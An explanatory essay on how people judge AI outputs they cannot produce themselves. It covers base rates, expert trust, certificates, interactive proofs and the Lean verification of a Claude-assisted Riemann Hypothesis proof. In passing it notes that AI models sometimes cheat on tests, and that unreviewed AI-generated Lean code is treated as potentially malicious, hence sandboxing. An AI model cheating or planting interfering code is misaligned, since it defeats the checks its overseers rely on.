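# Recognising intelligent output beyond human understanding, and how people misjudge what AI can do

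## Judging an answer you could not have produced

Computers now produce proofs, diagnoses and programs that the people receiving them could not have produced but still have to judge. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its mathematics library, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. According to International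 Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

The judge is the person, group or program that decides whether an output is good. Ground truth is whether an answer is right, regardless of whether anyone knows it. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, was already true during the 167 years when nobody could prove it. A judge makes a false rejection by calling a good output bad, and a false acceptance by calling a bad output good. Human experts also make these errors about each other's work. Quanta Magazine reported that an influential 1996 paper asserted that a certain mathematical object could not exist. An AI-assisted proof has since produced one, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The false acceptance lasted about thirty years and is arguably one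 reason people struggled to find the object.

People can agree that an answer is right and still disagree about what would make it good. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Someone who agrees with them can believe that the Riemann Hypothesis is true and still refuse to call 17 million lines of code a good proof. Ground truth, in the sense above, can't settle that disagreement, because it only establishes whether the answer is right.

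### Four errors

| Error | What kind of error it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge takes good work for a mistake or for mediocre work | False rejection | A referee marks an unfamiliar but valid step as a gap |
| The judge takes good work for cheating or malice | False rejection | A model solves a hard problem at once, and its testers wrongly conclude that it had seen the answer |
| The judge takes poor work for brilliance | False acceptance | A long, fluent argument wins over readers who cannot find the hole in it |
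| The judge stretches a sound verdict on one answer into a wrong view of the whole system | Neither: the verdict on the answer is correct | A model fails one problem, and a user decides that it cannot do mathematics |

Suspicion of cheating has its own row because a demonstration that the answer is right does nothing to remove it. A referee who called a proof mistaken has to give way once the proof checks out. A tester who thinks a model copied its answer already believes that the answer is right, and only evidence about how the model got there will change the tester's mind. (Models do sometimes cheat, so the tester cannot simply drop the suspicion.)

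Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis shows how a correct verdict can be stretched too far. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had attempted the problem and failed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. During the failed attempt, Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anyone who concluded from the failure that the system was no use for serious number theory was therefore already wrong on the day of the report. Alpöge announced the full proof three months later.

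### Three routes to a verdict

A judge can follow the reasoning, check the result, or trust the source.

A judge gains the most from following the reasoning, because it also brings understanding, but this takes nearly as much skill as producing the answer. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares the judge to a student evaluating a teacher's solution. Most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can spot an error in doctoral-level mathematics. The method can also stop working without anyone noticing. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives the example of chess, where for decades grandmasters could have graded a program's moves and produced a sensible ranking. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

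The second route is to test the result, which requires less understanding from the judge. Chess programs play each other, so their makers could rank them by who wins. A program that computes greatest common divisors should return 5 for 15 and 20, and a person who cannot read code can see whether it does. But one correct case does not show that the others are correct, and many tasks, such as Huyen's example of writing a good essay, have no clear test at all. One route can also take much longer than the other. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his machine checks of the Lean code finished without errors on 21 November. A day later, the explanation he was writing alongside them for human readers had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

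Most people can take neither route and have to trust somebody. A newspaper reader who believes the Riemann Hypothesis has been proved relies on the Lean communities, who in turn rely on their software.

The standard philosophical treatment of this third route is Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, which asks how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the question or has too little confidence in it to settle the dispute. Much of what the experts say rests on premises that the novice cannot verify, so the novice has to assess the experts instead. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for the purpose:

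- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other side
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people who know who is good in the field, among them degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

A novice who cannot judge an expert's current claim may still be able to judge the expert's earlier ones. Goldman points out that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. Hardly anyone can confirm a forecast of an eclipse decades ahead, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such forecasts right gives the novice evidence of expertise, even if the novice doesn't understand the method.

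Credentials are weaker evidence. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the two most prestigious awards in mathematics, the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Because of his standing, colleagues did not dismiss it at once. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the five-page paper incorrect or at best far from complete.

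Goldman also warns against just counting the experts on each side. If a hundred followers would repeat whatever their teacher said, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, and says that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Either way, a second opinion is more informative when it could have differed from the first. The same applies to software. Programmers have written Lean's core checker several times in different languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

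*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises a more basic objection. It accepts that Goldman's criteria are useful but argues that it takes real expertise to apply them in the depth a novice would need. It recommends giving up on the problem and working on better grounds for trust.

A dispute from the same week in November lends this some support. On the day of Alpöge's announcement Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis that he had written without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, in a New York Times report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doubted that much would come of it, on the strength of second-hand reports about earlier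 claims, and added that this could be a mistake. A novice with Goldman's list sees that Conrad knows the author best and also has the most obvious attachment to him, while Persiflage offers a track record from hearsay. The list does not tell the novice how to weigh the one against the other. (Masullo himself said that the paper was not yet fit for submission.)

Persiflage also set aside several AI-written critiques of Masullo's paper, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. This reasoning applies Goldman's track-record test to an AI used as a judge.

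### Why the same judge can be reliable or useless

How far to believe a judge's verdicts depends on both the judge's skill and the base rate, the share of good outputs among all those the judge sees.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 1,000 claimed proofs arrive and 5% are right, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 right proofs and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted proofs, or 32%, are right. If 60% of the claimed proofs were right instead, the same judge would accept 540 right proofs and 40 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted proofs would be right.

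| Out of 1,000 claimed proofs | 5% are right | 60% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted | 45 | 540 |
| Right, but rejected | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong, but accepted | 95 | 40 |
| Wrong, and rejected | 855 | 360 |
| Share of acceptances that are right | 32% (45 of 140) | 93% (540 of 580) |
| Share of rejections that are wrong proofs | 99% (855 of 860) | 86% (360 of 420) |

In both columns the judge decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. In the first, a rejection is almost certainly correct, but an acceptance is weak evidence that the proof is good. In the second, an acceptance is reliable, but the judge rejects 60 good proofs instead of 5.

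The same counting gives a general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of right proofs that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones, then the share of acceptances that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is right by *s*/*f*, which for this judge is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a 32% chance. If a second judge with the same error rates also accepts the proof, and errs independently of the first, the odds rise to 81 to 19, an 81% chance. If the second judge only copies the first, the chance stays at 32%, which is Goldman's point about the followers.

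Whether a stricter judge is better also depends on the base rate. Suppose the stricter judge accepts only 60% of correct proofs but just 2% of wrong ones. When 5% of the proofs are correct, switching to this judge keeps out 76 more wrong proofs and loses 15 more correct ones, a trade most people would accept. When 60% are correct, switching keeps out 32 more wrong proofs but loses 180 more correct ones, so it makes sense only if accepting one wrong proof does more harm than losing five or six correct ones. That may well be true when the proof concerns a drug or a bridge, but it is less plausible for a conjecture in pure mathematics.

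So habits of suspicion that were sensible with weak systems do more harm as the systems improve, and the people who hold those habits may not notice the change. Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis are an extreme case of a low base rate, since they appear every year and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, all of them the work of an AI model, seem far more likely to be correct. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) counted three retractions about a month later. Three is a minimum, since a month is a short time in which to read 722 papers, and nobody yet knows what share of them is correct. But a mathematician who treated those papers like the yearly crop of Riemann proofs would probably discard a great deal of correct work.

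Deciding which past claims to compare a new one with also takes judgement. Maier distinguishes Alpöge's announcement from the usual ones because Alpöge was a serious number theorist and had released something that a computer could check. Maynard put his own confidence at "98 or 99 percent" while others were still checking the code, far higher than the record of past claims alone would have justified.

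The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone used to the 60% column, where 93% of accepted proofs are correct, will be wrong about two in three if they keep trusting accepted proofs after a move to the 5% column. This can happen even if the system gets no worse. Its users may give it harder problems, or so many people may use it to produce claims that the good ones become a small share of the total.

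Experience corrects false acceptances more often than false rejections. People tend to discover a false acceptance when they build on the bad result, but a false rejection is usually set aside and not examined again. Manheim imagines an AI system that finds a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. The doctors count the finding as an error and lower the system's score, and they learn the truth only if somebody later checks which patients fell ill, which Manheim thinks unlikely. In the 60% column, one rejected proof in seven is right. The judge would have to recheck the rejected proofs to discover that, and a judge who learned the job when 5 in 860 of them were right has little reason to look.

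## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Testing a result is easiest when the answer comes with a certificate: extra information that lets a judge check it quickly without finding it again. The factors of a large number are a simple example. On 31 October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented this result to the American Mathematical Society:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

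Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the factors in minutes, since it takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Finding them was much harder. In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes how he first searched for a factor among the numbers up to sixteen million and found none. He then looked for two squares, *x*² and *y*², whose difference was the number, because *x*² − *y*² equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*). He worked out which remainders *x* could leave when divided by various small numbers, which narrowed *x* to values of the form 1,323,536,760*k* + 1,160,932,384, and more sifting led him to *k* = 287. Someone checking the result can ignore all of this, because the multiplication would prove just as much if Cole had guessed the factors.

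The usual story is that the search took Cole "three years of Sundays" and that he presented the result without saying a word. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces both details to the writer Eric Temple Bell, whose accounts historians tend to distrust. But Corry doesn't doubt that the calculation took a lot of effort.

People had made claims about this number before, but without a certificate. The French friar Marin Mersenne wrongly listed it as prime in 1644. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated it was not prime, but his test does not produce factors, so others had to trust his arithmetic or redo it. Corry describes how Lucas tested a larger number, 2¹²⁷ − 1, by moving pawns around a board of 127 by 127 squares for an estimated 170 to 300 hours. Lucas did this only once and kept no permanent record, so he claimed only that he "thought to have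 proved" the number prime. He was right, but no one could confirm it quickly.

A certificate supports only the specific claim it was made for. Cole's multiplication shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but not that the two factors are themselves prime. How much easier checking is than finding also depends on the tools available. MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* says a computer now finds Cole's factors in a few seconds. For longer numbers, finding the factors is still much harder than checking them. Corry reports that in 1997 a team led by Samuel Wagstaff used about 100,000 hours of computer time to split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits. Checking that answer takes 6,960 single-digit multiplications, which are tedious by hand but instant on a computer.

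### P and NP

Computer scientists describe this gap by how fast the work grows as questions get longer. P is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the correct answer is "no", no certificate passes the check. For example, 193,707,721 is the certificate for the question "Does 2⁶⁷ − 1 have a factor between 1 and 200 million?"

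As another example, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given 300 names, a program only has to check 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete.

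Every question in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that NP contains anything more. It is widely believed, but not proved, that answers to some questions in NP are fundamentally harder to find than to check. Nobody has ruled out a fast way of factoring large numbers either. If P = NP, a computer could find short certificates in polynomial time as well as check them. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that this would include finding the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

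On 3 December 2026 the question was still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks there are no good approaches to this. A reader named Patrick replied under the post that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians eventually proved it. This seems a fair objection to Fortnow's confidence about timing, but it doesn't bear on whether P ≠ NP is true.

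That October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off switches so that a long list of conditions all hold. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow any such algorithm must be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, treats the hypothesis as refuted and lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* is more cautious, because an independent examination of the claims was still under way in November. Even if the claims hold up, they don't settle whether P = NP, because an algorithm can refute the hypothesis and still take far longer than polynomial time.

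Then on 23 November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson went back up to 96%. The result concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such calculations could be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a task that is hard for them need not be hard for a computer in general. (Anthropic's proof passed checks in Lean, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's own documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.)

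An answer to P versus NP might make little practical difference to a judge. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that programs could work fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge who can ask questions can check more than a judge who only reads a certificate. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power questions a prover, who may have unlimited power and may be lying. The judge picks the questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them.

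The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same, for this purpose, if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. If they are the same, the relabelling is a certificate. If they are different, there is no relabelling to show, and the obvious check is to try them all. For 20 dots there are about 2.4 billion billion. Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are different. The judge can test the claim like this:

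1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The judge shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from A or from B.
4. The judge compares the answer with the coin, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover can always tell which one the judge shuffled. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and no amount of computing power can reveal how the coin landed. The prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right in 20 rounds out of 20.

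A colour-blind person could use the same method to test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. They would hide the balls behind their back, choose whether to swap them, then show them again and ask the friend whether the balls were swapped. Neither judge has to trust the prover or understand how the prover knows. But the judge doesn't learn why the graphs differ. And unlike Cole's factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them, a record of 20 correct answers would not convince a third person, because a judge who knew the coin tosses could have written it without the prover.

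Interactive proofs can settle many more kinds of question than the one in this example. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a judge can use them to settle exactly those questions that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. This theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as whether a list of conditions has no solution, and which player can force a win in many games of limited length.

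The proof turns claims into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree for at most 10 values of their variable, so a judge who compares them at a value picked at random from a million has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the difference. In the full protocol, the prover states a total over an enormous number of cases, and the judge uses random values to reduce this step by step to a claim about one case, which the judge can check alone. A prover who starts with a false total has to keep making false claims to stay consistent, so the last claim will also be false unless the judge happens to pick a value where the true and false polynomials agree.

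A judge can check even more with a second prover, provided the two provers cannot communicate. László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, which means that a judge with two or more such provers can check claims whose certificates would be exponentially long. The judge asks the provers overlapping questions, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms, and so can spot-check a certificate far too long to read. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and may even be two copies of one program, as long as neither learns what the judge asked the other. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge draw on this theory.

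| Class | Which questions it contains | What a weak judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can settle them in polynomial time | No help |
| NP | Every true "yes" has a short certificate | The certificate |
| PSPACE | A computer can settle them with a polynomial amount of memory | One prover to question |
| NEXP | Every true "yes" has a certificate, which may be exponentially long | Two provers who cannot confer |

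Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so two provers can establish some claims that no short certificate could. They have not proved that PSPACE is larger than P, or that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. Some indirect evidence suggests that the second prover matters. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that recent papers have constructed the first artificial setting in which two provers can do more than one. In this setting, everyone has access to the same black box. The result answers a question from Fortnow's 1989 doctoral thesis.

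### Where the advantage ends

These theorems guarantee that the judge can check an answer, but not that any real prover could supply one. Chess is an example, though the theory deals with generalised chess, played on boards of any size, because ordinary chess is a single finite game. The natural certificate for the claim that White can force a win is a complete strategy, with a reply to every move Black might make. If Black has 30 options on each of 40 moves, that strategy covers about 10⁵⁹ lines of play. Nobody knows of a short certificate for such claims in general. If they all had one, so would everything a computer can settle in exponential time, which few experts expect. The two-prover theorem does cover generalised chess, but the provers would first have to solve the game. Matches between programs show which one wins, but not whether it played the best moves.

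A claim that no better answer exists can also be hard to check, even when the answer itself is easy to check. Eurasia Review describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, and anyone with the data could confirm its length. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528. It took them until 20 May 2004, and computing equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, to close the 69-unit gap and prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

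The June result was still useful to a judge because it showed that any improvement would be less than a hundredth of one percent, although it did not show that the route was the best. Eurasia Review recommends that planning software report such limits with its plans, which seems sensible wherever someone can compute them. In principle, an interactive proof could also establish that no shorter route exists, but the general method requires the prover to add up values over all possible candidates, which can be far more work than finding a good route.

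More computing power is not enough to check claims about long-term consequences. Suppose an AI system recommends a flood barrier on the grounds that it will save more lives over a century than moving people inland. A judge can check the arithmetic and whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions about rainfall, migration and upkeep. But testing those assumptions takes evidence from the world, and some of it won't exist for decades. Even then, nobody will be able to see what would have happened under the option that wasn't chosen.

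Other tasks have a goal that nobody has written down exactly. A hospital might ask for the shortest delivery route for its medicines and get one with a valid certificate that it is the shortest, but the plan would still be bad if it left the driver no time to rest. The hospital could add a rule about rest, but it can't list in advance everything that would make it reject a plan. Most of what people want from a plan for a pleasant city may be unwritten.

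### A precise question and a judge who makes no slips

Interactive proofs need a precise question because "accept only true claims" has no meaning until the question fixes which claims are true. If someone copies graph A wrongly, the protocol will give a reliable answer about the wrong graph.

It also assumes that the judge follows the protocol exactly. If the judge misrecords the coin in one round out of 20, on average, an honest prover gets through 20 rounds without an apparent mistake only 36% of the time, so the judge rejects 64% of true claims. If the judge instead accepts 16 or more matches out of 20, an honest prover passes 99.7% of the time and a bluffing one about 0.6% of the time. With 100 rounds and a pass mark of 75, the bluffer's chance falls back below one in a million.

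Slips that the prover can exploit are worse. If the judge always takes a second longer to shuffle graph A than graph B, a prover who notices can answer every question correctly even when the graphs are the same, and extra rounds don't help. An ordinary proof of this kind therefore depends on the judge's secrecy and randomness as much as on the mathematics. People are not good at either, so a practical version would have to leave the coin tosses and shuffling to a program.

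### Intelligence as a relation between a system and a judge

If what a judge can detect depends on the judge's resources, so do judgements about whole systems. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) make this precise in *Pseudointelligence* by analogy with randomness. A coin toss is random enough for someone who calls it by eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land.

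In their definition, a capability μ is a standard of acceptable answers to a set of questions. An evaluator *e* puts questions to a model *g* without seeing inside it, then accepts it as the real capability or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts μ]|

and if this is no more than a small number ε, the evaluator cannot distinguish the model from the capability. Murty and colleagues apply the word "pseudointelligent" to the learning method that produces models, because they see intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities, not as the possession of one. The method qualifies, relative to a class of evaluators and a class of capabilities, if for each capability it very probably produces a model that the evaluator cannot distinguish from the real thing. The evaluator also learns from examples, drawn separately from the model's.

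Suppose a model has memorised every product of two whole numbers up to 99 and gets all others wrong. Two judges test it, and neither makes a mistake in checking its answers. The judge who asks only about numbers up to 99 will never distinguish it from a system that can multiply. The judge who picks both numbers at random up to 999 will catch it on the first question about 99% of the time.

Murty and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a model is intelligent should specify the evaluator and the capabilities, and that spending more on models calls for spending more on evaluation. They also argue that a model's assessment of itself cannot support the claim if the evaluator comes directly from the trained model, since it may share the model's gaps. These recommendations are reasonable, but the paper offers a framework and leaves to future work the proof of how much an evaluator needs to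 keep up with a model.

The definition also works poorly for systems that outperform their judges. If μ consists of human answers, a model that gives better answers fails because its answers are easy to tell apart from the human ones. Using correct answers for μ instead would require the evaluator to have examples of them, which nobody has for the hardest questions.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, avoids the first problem by asking the stronger system to imitate the weaker one. System A counts as at least as intelligent as system B if B, after a conversation, can hardly do better than chance at telling whether it was talking to A posing as B or to another copy of B. If A can pass as B but B cannot pass as A, A is strictly more intelligent. For this to give a ranking, if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, then A should be at least as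 intelligent as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of systems and a modified test, and says that some steps of the proof are informal.

Even as a comparison of two systems, the test can mislead. A system B that guesses will be right half the time against anyone, so everything counts as at least as intelligent as B, including a program that prints the same word forever. A program that plays better chess than any person might still fail to reproduce a beginner's particular mistakes. It would do worse on the test as a result, although few people would call that a weakness at chess.

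The claim "this system is intelligent" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim would include which tasks the system can do, which judge failed to tell it from a capable system, and what questions and how much time that judge had. A stronger judge may later overturn the verdict even if the system hasn't changed. Ability is still a matter of fact, though. If a system splits a 167-digit number into two factors, any judge who multiplies them correctly will get the original number. Where such a check exists, a weak judge who carries it out correctly can be as sure of the answer as a strong one.

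## Computer-checked proofs that no one yet understands

A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. A computer can check each step without an explanation of why the author chose it. This is how the Lean and Mathlib communities could vouch within a day for a proof that no one yet understands.

### Earlier computer proofs

Mathematicians have argued since 1976 about proofs that are too long for a person to check. That year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. Readers could follow the plan but had to trust the computer's check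 of the individual arrangements.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees worked on the proof for years. They reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not certify the computer calculations, and that they had run out of energy. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

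In both cases, people devised the argument and left the casework to a machine. With the Riemann Hypothesis, Claude also devised much of the argument, so a referee has no human plan to follow from start to finish.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The definitions fix what the words mean. For example, Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation that gives the next number. It then defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + (the number after *m*) = the number after (*n* + *m*).

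*Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, points out that two statements that look equally obvious need different proofs under these rules. The statement *n* + 0 = *n* is the first rule, but 0 + *n* = *n* needs a proof by induction. It holds for 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 by the first rule. If it holds for some number *m*, the second rule makes 0 + (the number after *m*) equal to the number after (0 + *m*), which is the number after *m*. So it also holds for the next number, and therefore for all of them.

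Nobody writes a long proof entirely at this level of detail. Authors use commands called tactics, which search for the missing steps. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain mistakes, but the kernel, a comparatively small program, checks the finished proof from the beginning and rejects it if any step is bad. It does the same when an AI model produces the steps, so a user who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the model.

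Lean's kernel checks proofs the way a compiler checks types in an ordinary programming language. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text", and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If someone gives that function a proof of something else, the kernel finds the mismatch, just as a compiler finds text where a program needs a number.

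Lean accepts three standard axioms without proof, and users can add their own. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the file will still compile, with a warning. Someone could use either method to "prove" anything. On request, Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, including any "sorry". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks anyone who claims a proof to confirm that it uses only the standard axioms and that Lean actually compiles the file containing the main theorem.

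Length makes little difference to this process. Alpöge's archive has about 175,000 source files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, with roughly 97 lines in each on average. The kernel checks each lemma once, and later lemmas can then use it by name. It checks the last line as strictly as the first, whereas a human reader who misjudged only one line in 100,000 would make about 170 mistakes in 17 million lines.

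A long proof needs a bigger computer to check it. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked the mathematician who writes Xena to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The code compiled on a machine that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

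People still have to read the theorem statement and any definitions it depends on, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's reference manual therefore treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions.

### Four tests, applied to the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. The Lean and Mathlib communities based their verdict on these questions.

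| Question | What it guards against | Result for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? | A valid proof of the wrong theorem | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Errors and missing pieces | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
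| Does the code prove that statement? | A theorem with the right name but different content | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Bugs in the checker, or code that interferes with it | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

A small mistake can make a statement wrong. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly, but other statements are much harder to read. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

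The classification of finite simple groups is an even more awkward case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom announced a formal proof that the known list of them is complete. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not expose those.

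The Riemann Hypothesis is much easier in this respect. Mathlib's version states that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it one. The definition of the zeta function takes more reading, but experts had read through it before there was any proof it could have been tailored to.

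After compiling the code, the communities still had to confirm that it proved this statement. An author could redefine a symbol somewhere in the 17 million lines so that a theorem called "Riemann Hypothesis" was about something else. To check, they wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. According to the Lean package site Reservoir, one of the tools they used, comparator, guarantees that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. These guarantees depend on a correct kernel and a working sandbox, a closed-off environment that stops the code from interfering with the rest of the computer.

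The sandbox is there because Lean code can run programs while it compiles. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to exploit a bug. For everyday work, according to the manual, the blue double tick beside a proved theorem is enough. For Alpöge's proof, the communities exported the proof as inert data and ran the checkers on that, so hidden code could not affect them.

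The kernel could also be wrong. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, meaning a bug that lets a false proof through, so the communities ran several checkers written by different programmers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, concluded that the proof could only be wrong if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the bugs would also have to let through the same false proof. There could also be an error in the formal statement of the hypothesis, but that seems unlikely because so many experts had looked at it. The communities certified only the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the same kind of prediction to a whole family of functions.

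### What Alpöge does not understand, and what the Clay Institute has decided

Alpöge can describe the strategy of the proof but not all of its contents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that tool with transformations applied one after another, and he credits Claude with finding the right number of them. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. His description of them draws on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

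He released no written proof. The same report mentions a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* gives 250,000 pages as the length of the solution. That figure is probably best ignored because, according to International Business Times Australia, Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about it.

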